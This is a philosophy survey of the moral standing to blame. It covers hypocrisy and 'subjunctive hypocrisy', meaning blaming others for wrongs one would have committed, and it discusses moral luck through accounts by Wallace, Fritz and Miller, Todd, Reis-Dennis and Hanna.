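# When One May Criticise Others for Failures One Would Have Shared

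## Blame, standing and moral luck

Standing to blame is a person's entitlement to blame a particular wrongdoer for a particular wrong. Moral philosophers distinguish it from whether the wrongdoer deserves blame, because someone can fully deserve blame and still fairly object to a particular person blaming them. Most of the literature concerns hypocrites, who blame others for failing standards that they fail themselves. A harder question is whether critics have standing if they have not failed but would have in the wrongdoer's circumstances.

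*Subjunctive Hypocrisy* (Isserow 2022) gives an everyday example of a hypocrite. Olivia throws a cigarette butt out of a car window. Owen, who litters constantly, blames her for it, and she asks who he is to blame her when he litters all the time. Her reply is fair, even though she did something wrong and does not deny it. She is telling Owen that it is not his place to complain.

### Wrongdoing, blameworthiness and standing

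Olivia did wrong by littering, because she broke a moral standard. She has no excuse, so she is also blameworthy, which means she deserves blame no matter who blames her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), most theorists think that a blameworthy person must be able to reason about how to behave and must have had control over the act, and innocent ignorance of the consequences usually excuses. People can therefore do wrong without being blameworthy, as when a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle.

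Standing, by contrast, depends on facts about the critic. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, quotes the political philosopher G. A. Cohen's list of three ways to try to blunt a critic's condemnation. Olivia could deny that she threw the butt. She could admit it and offer a justification or an excuse. Or she could dispute her critic's right to make the charge without answering the charge itself, which is what she does.

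Owen's loss of standing is fairly narrow. He may still blame Olivia for lying, if his own record on lying is good, and her tidier neighbours may blame her for the litter. The loss also does not settle what he ought to do, all things considered. Fritz and Miller defend the rule against hypocritical blame in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, but they treat missing standing as one weighty consideration against blaming someone, and they allow that blame without standing may sometimes be appropriate.

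### Blame as a feeling and as an act

Most writers on standing hold that blaming someone involves a reactive attitude as well as a judgement that she did wrong. The term "reactive attitude" comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, and it covers the emotions with which people respond to the way others regard and treat them. The blaming ones are resentment, indignation and, when the wrongdoer is oneself, guilt. A man who helps to plan a robbery may judge that his partner is doing wrong and yet admire his skill. On this view he does not blame his partner, because he feels no resentment or indignation towards him. Fritz and Miller define blaming someone as believing that she acted wrongly, or that something about her is morally bad, and feeling a negative reactive attitude towards her because of that belief.

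George Sher objects to the emotional account, arguing that people blame Nero for the burning of Rome without resenting him. Defenders of the account can answer that these people judge Nero blameworthy without blaming him. T. M. Scanlon instead takes blame to be a change in one's relationship with the wrongdoer, such as no longer confiding in a friend who has betrayed a secret. The choice between these accounts matters for standing, because a bad record seems to disqualify a critic from some responses but not others. Owen can surely believe that Olivia acted wrongly and wish that she had not, but his indignation seems objectionable. Reis-Dennis (2025), in *Blame's Topography*, goes further and argues that even resentment and righteous indignation are subject to different conditions.

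A person can also blame someone without expressing it, which Fritz and Miller call private blame. They point out that overt blame need not reach its target either, as when a man rages about the president to his friends in a bar.

Todd argues that people can have or lack standing to feel blame, not only to express it. In his example, Ian keeps interrupting his partner, Ira, in a way that shows a lack of respect, and two of Ian's friends notice. Julius doesn't do this in his own relationship, but Keegan often does. Ian could tell either friend to mind his own business, so suppose that both stay silent. Julius's unspoken indignation still seems appropriate, and he might even be at fault if he felt none. Keegan's seems out of place, even if nobody ever learns of it. Todd calls the standing to feel blame the basic moral standing, and concludes that Julius has it although he lacks the standing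 to express what he feels.

A referee for Todd's paper did not share this reaction and saw nothing wrong with Keegan's indignation at Ian. The referee thought Keegan's only fault was that he felt none towards himself. Todd replies with the example of a colleague who never answers email on time and never reproaches himself for it. His lack of self-reproach is already annoying, but he becomes more annoying when he complains about somebody else's late reply, so the complaint must add something objectionable of its own. The example works well for spoken blame but is less convincing about silent feelings, since the colleague speaks up. Tognazzini, in *On Losing One's Moral Voice*, thinks that standing applies to feelings too, but confines his analysis to blame expressed to the wrongdoer, where he finds the retort most forceful. Isserow applies the idea to both feelings and expressed blame.

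### Who may blame, and how

Blame can go wrong in several ways that have nothing to do with standing. Tognazzini separates them by varying a single case. A philosopher hears that her friend Joshua has published an astonishingly uncharitable account of one of her arguments, and she blames him for it. If the story is false, Joshua is not blameworthy. If it is true, but he has since apologised and asked the journal to retract the paper, rejecting everything he submits from then on would be out of proportion. If it is true, but she heard it only from a notorious liar, she is blaming him on bad evidence. Even if Joshua did it, she has read the paper herself, and her anger fits the offence, her blame can still go wrong if she routinely does the same thing to other people's arguments.

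Rules about evidence and proportion are procedural norms, which concern how to blame, while norms of standing concern who may blame. In *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, Yaure (2025) compares blame to a court case, where the accuracy of blame corresponds to the verdict, its severity to the sentence, and standing to jurisdiction. Just as a court does not acquire jurisdiction by getting the facts right, a person does not acquire standing by blaming accurately.

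Todd finds four conditions on standing in the literature:

- Non-hypocrisy: the critic's blame would not be hypocritical.
- Non-involvement: the critic had no part in the wrong itself.
- Warrant: the critic has adequate evidence that the wrongdoer is blameworthy.
- Business: the wrong is some concern of the critic's.

One could dispute whether they belong on the same list. Warrant looks like a procedural norm, and both Todd and Isserow treat it as one. A critic who is asked "who are you to blame me?" cannot answer by producing more evidence, because the wrongdoer is not disputing the evidence.

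Todd and Isserow disagree about the business condition. Isserow imagines a couple quarrelling over stolen cheesecake, and a neighbour who puts his head through the kitchen window to join in. She thinks the neighbour may think less of the thief but lacks the standing even to resent him. Todd thinks such an onlooker has the standing to resent the thief, but not to say anything.

Cohen regarded involvement as a separate way of losing standing. A Nazi officer who orders an atrocity cannot condemn the soldier who carries it out, although everyone else can. Todd answers with an officer who secretly opposes the regime. To keep his cover, he must order a soldier to raise the alarm if prisoners escape, and he picks the soldier he thinks is most likely to disobey. The soldier obeys, and the prisoners die. The officer seems fully entitled to blame the soldier for following the order, even though he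 gave it himself. If so, the ordinary Nazi officer loses standing because he approves of the result, not because he gave the order, and the case is again one of hypocrisy.

The non-hypocrisy condition covers, or nearly covers, the critic who would have done the same. Neal Tognazzini and Justin Coates have discussed a further requirement, that the critic would not have acted as the wrongdoer did. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a real condition on standing and, if it is, whether it adds anything to the non-hypocrisy condition.

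Yaure doubts that standing is a distinct requirement. He thinks a hypocrite's record matters as evidence, because it gives others reason to suspect that the hypocrite has misjudged the wrong or its gravity. If the blame is stipulated to be accurate and proportionate, Yaure finds no clear intuition that anything is wrong with it. But Keegan's blame seems to meet both conditions, since Ian really is behaving badly and nothing in the story makes Keegan's indignation excessive. Readers who still find it objectionable have some reason to think that standing matters in its own right. Those who side with Todd's referee will lean towards Yaure's view.

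### Four kinds of luck

Owen's own conduct counts against him, but another critic may have a clean record only because he was lucky. Philosophers discuss such cases as moral luck, starting from the control principle, according to which people are morally assessable only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states the principle with a corollary, that two people deserve the same moral assessment if they differ only in ways that neither of them could control. Both ideas fit ordinary reactions. If someone treads on a stranger's toes because a third person pushed her, she is not to blame, and the stranger's anger tends to vanish when he finds out.

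Much of everyday judgement nonetheless conflicts with the principle. Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) is the classic statement of this conflict. He defines moral luck as occurring when a significant aspect of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control, yet people still judge him for it. He distinguishes four kinds.

Resultant luck is luck in how a person's choices turn out. Two drunk drivers each swerve on to the pavement. One finds it empty and the other kills a pedestrian. They were equally reckless, but the driver who killed someone will face much harsher reproach.

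Circumstantial luck is luck in the moral tests a person faces. A man who would run away from danger may never meet any, and so never disgrace himself.

Constitutive luck is luck in one's inclinations, capacities and temperament. People will think worse of someone for envy he did not choose, even if he warmly congratulates his rival and does nothing to spoil the rival's success.

Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what one does. If a thief's decision to steal resulted from causes at work before his birth, it is hard to see how he controlled it. This is the old problem of free will, and some philosophers regard causal luck as a redundant category because constitutive and circumstantial luck together cover it.

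Nagel thought that applying the control principle consistently would leave almost nothing to judge, and he saw no solution. On circumstantial luck, he described ordinary practice without trying to justify it: "We judge people for what they actually do or fail to do". Most citizens of Nazi Germany failed a test that the citizens of other countries never faced. Some of those others would have behaved just as badly, but they did not, so they are not culpable in the same way.

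Nagel's remark is about blameworthiness. A person who would have collaborated, but did not, is not guilty of collaboration. The remark does not settle whether he has the standing to be indignant at those who did.

Critics with resultant luck and critics with circumstantial luck also differ in what they have done. The drunk driver who met nobody still drove drunk, so he is an ordinary hypocrite if he blames the other driver for drink-driving. The untested coward has not run away from anything, so his fault, if he has one, lies in what he is disposed to do.

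### The critic with a clean record

In an example from Isserow, Sam blames Sally for throwing a cigarette butt out of a car window. Sam has never littered, but he is disposed to do the same in a similar situation. Philosophers call this subjunctive hypocrisy, which means blaming someone for a wrong that one has not committed but would have committed in the same circumstances.

A case that tests whether subjunctive hypocrisy removes standing must have nothing else wrong with the blame. Suppose Sally is blameworthy and has no excuse. Sam knows what she did, had no part in it, and has a legitimate concern in the matter. His anger is no greater than the offence deserves, and he has never done anything of the kind. But with the character he has now, he would have thrown the cigarette butt too if he had been in her situation. Does he have the standing to blame her?

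## Why one's own wrongdoing might remove the standing to blame

Whether Sam may blame Sally depends on why Owen may not blame Olivia. Owen has littered and Sam has not. But Owen may have lost his standing only because of something that usually goes with littering, such as an unwillingness to criticise himself or an indifference to litter. Sam could have the same fault.

The philosopher Macalester Bell has asked why hypocrisy would take away the standing to blame when other faults do not. People can be mean, petty, stingy or arrogant when they blame others, but hardly anyone thinks that an arrogant man loses the right to complain when somebody robs him. An explanation therefore has to do more than show that hypocrisy is a fault. Fritz and Miller (2019), in *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame*, think that every account must meet this challenge, and that only their own does.

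### A duty to examine oneself

R. Jay Wallace proposed an influential explanation in 2010, which Todd sets out and criticises in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*. Wallace argues that because blame is unpleasant, everyone has an interest in avoiding other people's disapproval, and morality protects that interest as long as a person meets moral requirements. When Owen blames Olivia for something he has also done, he treats her as having lost this protection while acting as though he still has it. On Wallace's view, Owen therefore gives his own interests more weight than hers, which violates the equal standing of persons.

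Wallace concludes that everyone has a general obligation to look critically at their own conduct and attitudes, and that blaming someone else strengthens it. Owen could blame Olivia for littering, despite his own past littering, if he faced up to what he did and judged it as he judges her littering. He goes wrong by blaming her without doing so.

This explanation has trouble with blame that nobody hears. Wallace thinks that silent hypocritical blame is objectionable, but Owen's silent indignation exposes Olivia to no disapproval that she would notice. Fritz and Miller allow that Wallace might reply that people also have an interest in escaping private blame. Todd raises a harder case, blame directed at fictional characters. A man who bullies his family may fume at King Joffrey, a villain in *Game of Thrones*, and the person watching with him could fairly say that he is in no position to talk.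 Nobody owes Joffrey anything, so the fault cannot lie in treating Joffrey's interests as less important. Readers who doubt that anyone really blames fictional characters can instead imagine a shopkeeper who blames a shoplifter he wrongly believes exists. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends explanations based on moral equality against three challenges, including one about internal blame.

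Todd also asks how strong the duty of self-scrutiny is. If blaming someone only adds weight to a general obligation to examine oneself, a hypocrite might neglect to do so on one occasion without violating anything. If every episode of blame creates a new duty, as every promise does, then nearly everybody violates it. Suppose a friend promises to collect a traveller from the airport and fails to turn up, without an excuse. The traveller is annoyed and doesn't review her own record of keeping promises. If she is reliable, she seems to have done nothing wrong. Wallace could reply that the duty binds only people who would find something if they looked. But then the important difference between the hypocrite and the traveller would be what each would find, and the failure to look would explain little.

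Sam probably keeps his standing on Wallace's account, which requires critics to give up their protection from blame for infractions of the same kind. Sam has committed no such infractions, although if he looked honestly at his attitudes, he might have to admit that he would have thrown the butt too.

### Making an exception of oneself

Fritz and Miller keep Wallace's idea of equality but drop the appeal to the unpleasantness of blame. They look instead at whom a person is disposed to blame. Someone has what they call a differential blaming disposition, with respect to a norm, if:

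- she is disposed to blame others for violating the norm;
- she is not disposed to blame herself for violating it; and
- she has no justifiable reason for the difference.

In their original paper, a hypocrite is someone who has this disposition and is also blameworthy for violating the norm.

Fritz and Miller reach their definition of hypocrisy by ruling out simpler ones. If hypocrisy were just blaming others for what one has done oneself, a remorseful exam cheat would be a hypocrite for blaming another cheat. Adding that the hypocrite fails to blame herself is not enough. A woman who once made a rude remark to a colleague, has forgotten it, and has since become more considerate does not blame herself either, but she would if someone reminded her. Fritz and Miller think that she has the standing to blame others for rudeness. They also think that a woman who often lies from weakness of will,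 and feels awful every time, has the standing to blame others for lying. A long record of lying is only evidence of the hypocritical disposition, and a person regains her standing once that disposition has gone.

Their argument that the disposition removes standing has six steps:

1. A hypocrite about a norm has a differential blaming disposition with respect to it.
2. Anyone with that disposition rejects, at least implicitly, the impartiality of morality with respect to the norm.
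3. The equality of persons entails that morality is impartial, so anyone who rejects the impartiality rejects the equality.
4. The equality of persons is what gives people the right to blame each other, so the hypocrite rejects the ground of her own right.
5. Someone who rejects the ground of a right forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable.
6. The hypocrite therefore forfeits the right to blame others for violating the norm.

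The argument depends mostly on its fourth and fifth steps. For the fourth, Fritz and Miller argue that all persons have a basic right to blame, and that only their equal personhood could explain why they all have it. A case from January 2019 counts against the alternative they consider, that the right depends on good character. A fire cut off the power at a detention centre in Brooklyn, and the warden did not restore it for a week, in bitter cold. The prisoners had every right to be angry with him, whatever they had done themselves. For the fifth step, Fritz and Miller describe a son who disowns his parents and returns years later to demand his inheritance. He cannot claim it as their son, because he has rejected that relationship. The comparison is imperfect, because the son leaves openly and on purpose, while a hypocrite may sincerely believe in equality and still excuse herself. Fritz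 and Miller hold that implicitly rejecting equality is enough to lose the right to blame.

If the argument works, it answers Bell. An arrogant man may look down on litterers because he finds it easy not to litter, but still be fully prepared to blame himself if he ever lapses. He keeps his right to blame them because he makes no exception of himself.

The main objection is that the argument seems to disqualify too many people. Steps 2 to 5 apply even if the favoured person is someone other than oneself. Someone infatuated with a friend might blame everyone who lies, including herself, except the friend. The argument implies that she forfeits the right to blame anybody for lying, and Fritz and Miller accept this.

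Todd rejects the view that blaming people unequally for similar wrongs removes the standing to blame. He imagines the terrorists who attacked Paris and Orlando telling Westerners that they have no right to complain, because they hardly noticed a similar attack in Turkey. The unequal concern may be a serious fault, but it would be bizarre if it took away their right to complain. If the terrorists instead accused Westerners of killing civilians themselves, by supporting governments that bomb them, Westerners could not admit the charge and carry on blaming. In Todd's more ordinary case, a man complains when his colleague Ellie answers emails late but never when Suilin does. Ellie would do better to say that he is unfairly using his right to blame than to say that he has no such right.

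Fritz and Miller reply that inconsistency has different causes. A mother may rage at the drunk driver who hit her child but feel only a little indignation at one in the news who hit someone else's child. Her reactions differ because her emotional resources are limited, not because she thinks the other child matters less. Most Westerners who overlooked the attack in Turkey may be like her. Fritz and Miller do not find it odd to say that someone who really does value Turkish lives less lacks the standing to blame a terrorist. They suspect that Todd's example is forceful because the speaker is a terrorist.

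This is a fair answer about Paris but a weak one about the emails, where the speaker is only a colleague. There Fritz and Miller rely on the principle that being disposed to blame unfairly removes the right to blame. They compare blame with capital punishment, which nobody has the right to administer unless he is disposed to do so fairly. But many people think a power to execute needs a special justification, and annoyance about an email does not seem to need one.

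Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raises another objection. He coined the word "hypercrite" for someone who blames himself more severely than he blames others. Suppose Adrian steals ten dollars from a wealthy person and blames himself harshly, but only mildly disapproves when Beth steals everything a poor person owns. Adrian ranks himself below other people, so, like the hypocrite, he seems to deny that persons are equal. Yet Beth could hardly dismiss his disapproval by saying that he is too hard on himself.

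In *Two Problems of Self-Blame for Accounts of Moral Standing*, Fritz and Miller (2021) accept that Adrian has no standing. They argue that his disposition shows disrespect for himself, and that people cannot waive every duty they owe to themselves. They also point out that nobody has explained why hypocrites should lose their standing when hypercrites keep it. But the intuition about Beth is strong, and they concede that some of it will be hard to dispel.

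Sam's standing depends on how he would treat his own littering. He is not a hypocrite under the original definition, because he has violated nothing. But the argument from step 2 onwards requires only the disposition, and the 2019 paper defines hypocritical blame by the disposition alone. Sam therefore loses his standing if he would let himself off, and keeps it if he would blame himself as readily as he blames Sally, though he would have thrown the butt in either case.

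### A lack of commitment

Todd thinks that Owen's past matters only as evidence. A man who litters constantly shows that he does not much care about what makes littering wrong, and this lack of care removes his standing. On Todd's commitment account, a critic has the standing to blame if and only if he is morally committed to the values that condemn the act. To be committed, he must at least endorse those values as genuine and have some motivation to act on them.

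In Todd's example, Paul leaves his wife and newborn child at 25 to travel the world. By 45 he has reconciled with them and is devoted to them, and he hears that another young man has left his family in the same way. A referee for Todd's paper thought "who are you to blame him?" would be a fair response. Todd disagrees, because standing, once lost, could then never be regained. He thinks Paul's past affects only the form his blame should take. Paul cannot claim not to understand how anyone could do such a thing, because he does. He may also need years to recover his reputation as a reliable judge of right and wrong, but Todd distinguishes that reputation from the standing to blame.

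Fritz and Miller object that ordinary hypocrites can pass Todd's test. If Owen's indignation is genuine, he presumably endorses the rule against littering, and he may have some motivation to follow it, even if he always does what is convenient instead. Todd needs to say how much commitment is enough. He also has no answer to Bell. On why someone without the commitment lacks standing, Todd suggests that perhaps "he just does", meaning that this may be a basic moral fact with no deeper explanation. Todd admits that this conclusion is disappointing.

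In *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*, Piovarchy tries to supply the missing explanation. He draws on David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas's theory that blame is a costly signal. Blaming someone is usually unpleasant, risks retaliation, and may mean losing the benefits of cooperating with them. People who do not care about a norm seldom blame others for breaking it, so blame helps others tell who will follow the norm and enforce it.

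Such information is valuable because most people cooperate only if they expect enough others to do so. Someone who stops cooperating after seeing three others cheat may become the fourth cheat who leads another person to stop. Hypocrites signal a commitment they do not have, and if enough of them did so unchallenged, people would stop relying on the signal. Piovarchy thinks people may object to a hypocritical remark even if that particular remark does no harm. Similarly, basketball's rules against fouls exist to keep the game fair and enjoyable, but referees penalise a foul even when it gained the player nothing.

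The theory suggests a reply to Bell, since an arrogant person's blame can be an honest signal of what he cares about. It also explains why critics who admit to the same fault meet less hostility, because the admission cancels part of what their blame would otherwise convey. It is less convincing about silent blame, which conveys nothing. And a public interest in reliable signals is a better explanation of why others may object to Owen than of why his own feelings are out of place.

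On Todd's account, Sam lacks standing despite his clean record if he would have thrown the butt because he does not care enough about litter. Piovarchy is open to basing standing on either the commitment a critic actually has or the commitment he has shown. If shown commitment is what counts, Sam keeps his standing.

In *Explaining Loss of Standing to Blame*, Snedegar contrasts explanations that point to a fault in the critic, such as making an exception of himself, with explanations based on relative moral status. On the relative view, a critic has standing only if he has complied with the norm better than the person he blames. Todd's later "be better" norm is one such rule. Sam, who has never littered, clearly meets this requirement.

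### Blame as part of a conversation

Owen might also be treating Olivia wrongly. Upadhyaya, in *The good and the wrong of hypocritical blaming*, argues that people who hold others to account should be willing to reason with them about their own, similar failings. Hypocrisy undermines this shared reasoning. Owen wants Olivia to answer for her litter without discussing his own. Even if his complaint is better than silence, it falls short of what he owes her.

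Cristina Roadevin has a related view, which Fritz and Miller discuss. Suppose Harvey once cheated on Laura and never apologised. Laura then has an affair and lies about it, and Harvey blames her. Roadevin argues that Harvey is demanding an apology while he still owes one, and that he must clear his own moral debt first. Fritz and Miller ask why an unpaid debt should remove the right to make demands. This is a good question, since people who owe money can still ask for money owed to them. Upadhyaya can say more in reply, because someone who refuses to discuss his own conduct spoils the exchange he started.

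Neither view fits silent blame well, since Keegan, who is indignant at Ian but does not say so, starts no conversation and demands no apology. Roadevin accepts this limit and discusses only expressed blame. Bell's challenge is also hard to answer on either view, because an arrogant critic may be as unwilling to discuss his own failings as a hypocrite is.

On Roadevin's view, Sam keeps his standing because he has done nothing that calls for an apology. On Upadhyaya's view, he may have to be willing to talk about his own weakness, if a weakness that has never led him to litter counts as a similar failing.

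### Looking down and looking up

All these accounts treat blame as one thing with one set of conditions. Reis-Dennis thinks this is a mistake, and that wrongdoers' blame need not be hypocritical. He asks whether particular emotions are fitting, meaning whether they represent their objects accurately.

His main example is a newlywed couple who have split the thank-you notes for their wedding presents. The husband puts off his half for months and feels worse and worse about it. When he finally sits down to write, his wife walks in, groans, and says that she should probably start on hers. He can reasonably think that they have both behaved badly. But he cannot fittingly feel righteous indignation, which involves looking down on someone from a position of supposed purity, because he is no purer than she is. Resentment would also be unfitting, because a resentful person feels that someone has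 wrongly risen above him and wants to bring her back down, whereas the husband and wife have wronged each other equally, so neither has risen above the other.

The husband's guilt shows that he cares about standards, so he is not a hypocrite in the traditional sense, someone who deceives others by pretending to care. If he is nonetheless indignant with his wife, he has probably persuaded himself that his own delay was not as bad as hers. Reis-Dennis calls this self-deception conceit. One might rely on a conceited man where one would not rely on a hypocrite, and still find his company harder to bear. The case counts against Todd's account, because the husband's indignation is out of place even though he is committed to the value.

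Reis-Dennis gives other counterexamples to Wallace and to Fritz and Miller. In one, a man is disappointed that his sister gave up her childhood ambitions, but he isn't disappointed in himself because he has a low opinion of his own abilities. In another, a policeman distrusts a partner whom he saw planting evidence, although he has recently planted some himself and thinks himself entirely trustworthy. Both men apply unequal standards and neither examines himself, yet the disappointment and the distrust are fitting.

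Defenders of the other accounts could say that disappointment and distrust are not really blame. Reis-Dennis therefore turns to anger and tells a story from his childhood summer camp. Each year the boys in his bunk picked one boy among them to torment, and one of last year's bullies became this year's victim. If the new victim were righteously indignant, the others could roll their eyes. But he could fittingly resent them, since they really had put him beneath them and he wanted his place back. He has less reason to resent one of them, last year's victim, who is only getting even.

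The account explains fewer cases than it first seems to. Todd imagines Paul telling the 25-year-old that he was once just as selfish and made the same excuses. Paul is blaming him, perhaps angrily, but does not claim to be pure himself. If people can blame angrily without claiming purity, then Owen could be angry with Olivia without thinking himself any better, and his anger would still seem objectionable to many people. Reis-Dennis could reply that he set out to describe only some familiar kinds of blame, but then something else would have to explain why Owen's anger seems objectionable.

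Reis-Dennis writes about critics who have actually done the act, so we have to infer what he would say about Sam. Sam's indignation is fitting if it implies only that his record is cleaner than Sally's, but not if it implies that his character is better. If the cigarette butt lands in Sam's garden, he can fittingly resent it in either case, because Sally has wronged him and he has not wronged her.

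### Blaming oneself

Todd and Rabern argue in *The paradox of self-blame* that the rule against hypocritical blame seems to prevent wrongdoers from blaming themselves. In their example, Jones, caught in adultery for the third time, is asked how he feels about his moral failings. He replies that he is in no position to cast blame, since he has been known to commit adultery himself. The reply is absurd, but it seems to follow from the rule that adulterers cannot blame adulterers.

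One could exempt self-blame from the rule. Todd and Rabern reply with the example of a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, growing angry with whoever is making the mess, until he sees in a mirror that he is the culprit. They argue that he lacked the standing to be angry with the messy shopper, even though that shopper was himself. Another option is to say that a wrongdoer has standing provided he also blames himself. But then blaming himself would give him the standing to do so, when he should have needed that standing first. Todd and Rabern conclude that people should never blame themselves.

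Fritz and Miller think that the paradox rests on too crude a rule. A devoted mother who once loses her temper with her child is still committed to keeping it, and she may be entirely ready to blame herself, so both Todd's original account and theirs give her the standing to do so. A hypocrite does lack the standing to blame himself, but he can regain it by first becoming disposed to blame himself and others equally, and he will normally have done so by the time he feels guilty.

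This reply is good, but it works only if standing depends on the critic's present attitudes. It does not help explanations based on relative moral status, because nobody has complied with a norm better than he himself has. So the explanation that most clearly lets Sam blame Sally also has the most trouble with ordinary guilt.

### Doubts about the norm

Some philosophers respond to these difficulties by doubting that there is any such norm. Bell argues that blame can teach and motivate people even when it comes from someone morally corrupt. She also fears that conditions on standing would leave hardly anyone able to blame, because nearly everyone has lied or cheated at some time. Fritz and Miller answer the second point convincingly, since on their account past wrongdoing alone does not remove standing. They reply to the first that Bell confuses the value of blaming with the right to blame,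 but this will satisfy only people who already accept that there is a separate right.

Matt King rejects the language of standing altogether. As Reis-Dennis summarises him, King thinks that hypocrites violate norms of priority, because they attend to other people's faults when they should attend to their own. On this view, Owen is like a man who tidies his neighbour's garden while his own is overgrown.

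Daniela Dover denies that any general norm forbids people to criticise others for what they do themselves. When such criticism grates, she argues, the problem is either the critic's behaviour, which may be weak-willed or self-indulgent, or the criticism itself, which may be priggish or harsh. Reis-Dennis agrees that there is no general norm, but thinks Dover underrates how often people object to the combination of the behaviour and the criticism. His example of the newlyweds supports this. If the husband had written his notes on time, his indignation might still have been harsh, but his wife could not have told him to get off his high horse for the same reason.

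If Bell or Dover is right, what Sam would have done cannot remove his standing to blame Sally, because even Owen's actual littering does not remove Owen's. King might tell Sam to work on his own character first, but that would not show that Sam lacks a right to complain about the litter.

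## Arguments that would-have-been wrongdoing also removes standing

Most writers on hypocrisy think that Owen has lost the standing to blame Olivia, and several think that Sam has also lost the standing to blame Sally. Isserow calls the view of this second group the Symmetry View. It holds that a critic lacks the standing to blame someone for a wrong if he has committed a similar wrong or is disposed to commit one in similar circumstances.

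People regularly treat the retort "you would have done the same" as a fallacy. *You Would Sing Another Tune* (2012) discusses it as a "subjunctive tu quoque" and asks when a speaker's hypothetical inconsistency is nonetheless relevant. The retort fails as a defence of the act, because littering is no better if Sam would also have done it. But Sally may be using it to challenge Sam's standing, and then she needs a reason why littering he never did should count against him.

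### The argument from luck

Nagel's best-known example of circumstantial luck involves two Germans. One becomes an officer in a concentration camp. The other leaves for Argentina on business in 1930 and leads a quiet and harmless life there, but would have become a camp officer if he had stayed. Suppose that the emigrant hears about the camps and is indignant at the officer. The case for denying him the standing to be indignant runs roughly as follows:

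1. The emigrant has the same relevant flaw as the officer, and only circumstances beyond his control kept him from acting on it.
2. A difference in standing can never be merely a difference in luck.
3. The officer lacks the standing to blame others for what they did in the camps.
4. The emigrant therefore lacks it too.

The first premise needs care because staying in Germany would also have changed the emigrant. Years under the regime might have made him crueller than he ever was in Argentina, and it would be odd to hold against him a character he never acquired. Isserow therefore takes the flaw to be one he already has, a readiness to give in to corrupt and intimidating authorities.

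The premise also assumes that there is a fact about what he would freely have done. Some libertarians, who believe that free choices cannot be causally determined, deny this. Hartman explains their reason in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*. If the choice is undetermined, then among possible histories that match exactly up to the moment of choosing, the man joins the camp staff in some and refuses in others. So it is not simply true that he would have joined. Michael Zimmerman suggests using probabilities instead, so that a man might be 99 per cent likely to have done the deed. But Hanna (2012) points out in *Moral Luck Defended* that luck would then no longer be the whole difference between the two men, because one chose to do it and the other might have refused.

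If we set this problem aside, the argument depends mostly on its second premise, since hardly anyone would defend the officer's standing while he remains unrepentant. In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, Todd supports this premise with the example of three shop owners, each furious that someone has shoplifted from him. Simon often shoplifts from others. Sebastian never has, but only because his car broke down or the shop was closed whenever he set out to. Samuel has never set out, because he has no car and there is nothing worth robbing within walking distance, which he regrets. Sebastian can hardly defend his outrage by saying that he has never stolen anything, since only circumstances stopped him. Todd thinks the same is true of Samuel, and that all three equally lack standing.

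These verdicts are persuasive, but Samuel differs greatly from the emigrant. Samuel wants to steal and lacks only the means, while the emigrant has no wish to work in a camp and may never have thought about it. Hanna notices a similar gap between the emigrant and Georg, a would-be assassin who cannot shoot because a truck blocks his view. Luck interferes with Georg's plans, but the emigrant has no such plans. One can therefore agree that would-be thieves like Samuel lack the standing to be outraged at theft, and still think that the emigrant may be outraged at the camps.

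Todd's more general reason is that moral distinctions between people should depend only on what they control. He admits this is controversial. His claim resembles the control principle's corollary about people who differ only by luck, which philosophers have mostly debated as a claim about blameworthiness.

### Whether the lucky are equally blameworthy

Hartman discusses the corollary using an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Judge Actual and Judge Counterfactual would each freely take a bribe if offered one, but only Judge Actual gets an offer, and he takes it. Zimmerman thinks they deserve the same degree of blame. He grants that Judge Counterfactual is not responsible for taking a bribe, since he took none. But Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility, which is what someone is responsible for, from its degree. On his view, a person can be responsible to a high degree because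 of what he would have done, even if there is nothing he is responsible for.

If Zimmerman is right, little more is needed to reach the Symmetry View. The emigrant would be as guilty as the officer, and it would be hard to see why he should be in a better position to condemn the camps. Most people do not regard him as equally guilty, and the philosopher Norvin Richards offers an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richards holds that people do judge one another for what they would have done, and that what they actually do is usually the best evidence of it. On this view, the emigrant is treated more gently because nobody knows enough about him, even though he deserves no better than the officer.

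Hanna calls the appeal to what people would have done the "counterfactual gambit" and argues that it fails. He accepts the control principle for the sake of argument, but denies that the corollary follows from it. Judge Actual controlled whether he took the bribe, and he is blameworthy for taking it. Judge Counterfactual was never offered a bribe, so he did nothing of that kind to be blamed for. This does not mean he deserves credit for staying honest.

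Hanna's main counterexample is Jimmy, who has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. Jimmy knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he regularly avoids driving past then. It seems wrong to call him as culpable as someone who breaks the promise, because he is taking trouble to keep it.

A defender of the gambit might reply that what people would do counts against them only when they cannot control whether they face the temptation. Jimmy can control this, so he would escape blame. But if the McDonald's closes, Jimmy can no longer choose whether to drive past it while it is open, so on this proposal he becomes as culpable as a promise-breaker. This is absurd, and it makes his culpability depend on luck, which the gambit was supposed to prevent.

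Jimmy might have reason to work on his weakness, since he could easily find himself outside the restaurant by accident. Hanna's other example, Jenny, lives in a peaceful and isolated utopia. She has never developed the traits that help people resist tyranny, and she would collaborate if she lived in something like Nazi Germany. Hanna thinks that culpability involves responding badly to reasons. Unlike Jimmy, Jenny has no strong reason to worry about how she would behave in circumstances so remote from her own, so it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

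Hartman imagines a case in which someone is blamed for what he would have done. Charles enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. If he lost his job, which he values above almost everything, he would go to a casino and lose the family's savings. His wife Jan knows this and resents him for it now. If Zimmerman is right about blameworthiness, her resentment is appropriate. But Charles has kept his job, thinks that gambling away one's savings is wrong, and has no intention of doing it. Nothing in his actual thoughts or conduct gives Jan grounds for protest, and he has nothing to apologise for. The example also counts against Richards's explanation, because Jan's resentment still seems absurd even though she has no shortage of evidence.

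Another objection to Zimmerman's view is that it seems to make everyone infinitely blameworthy and infinitely praiseworthy, since there is no end to the circumstances a person might have faced. What people actually do would then make almost no difference to their moral record.

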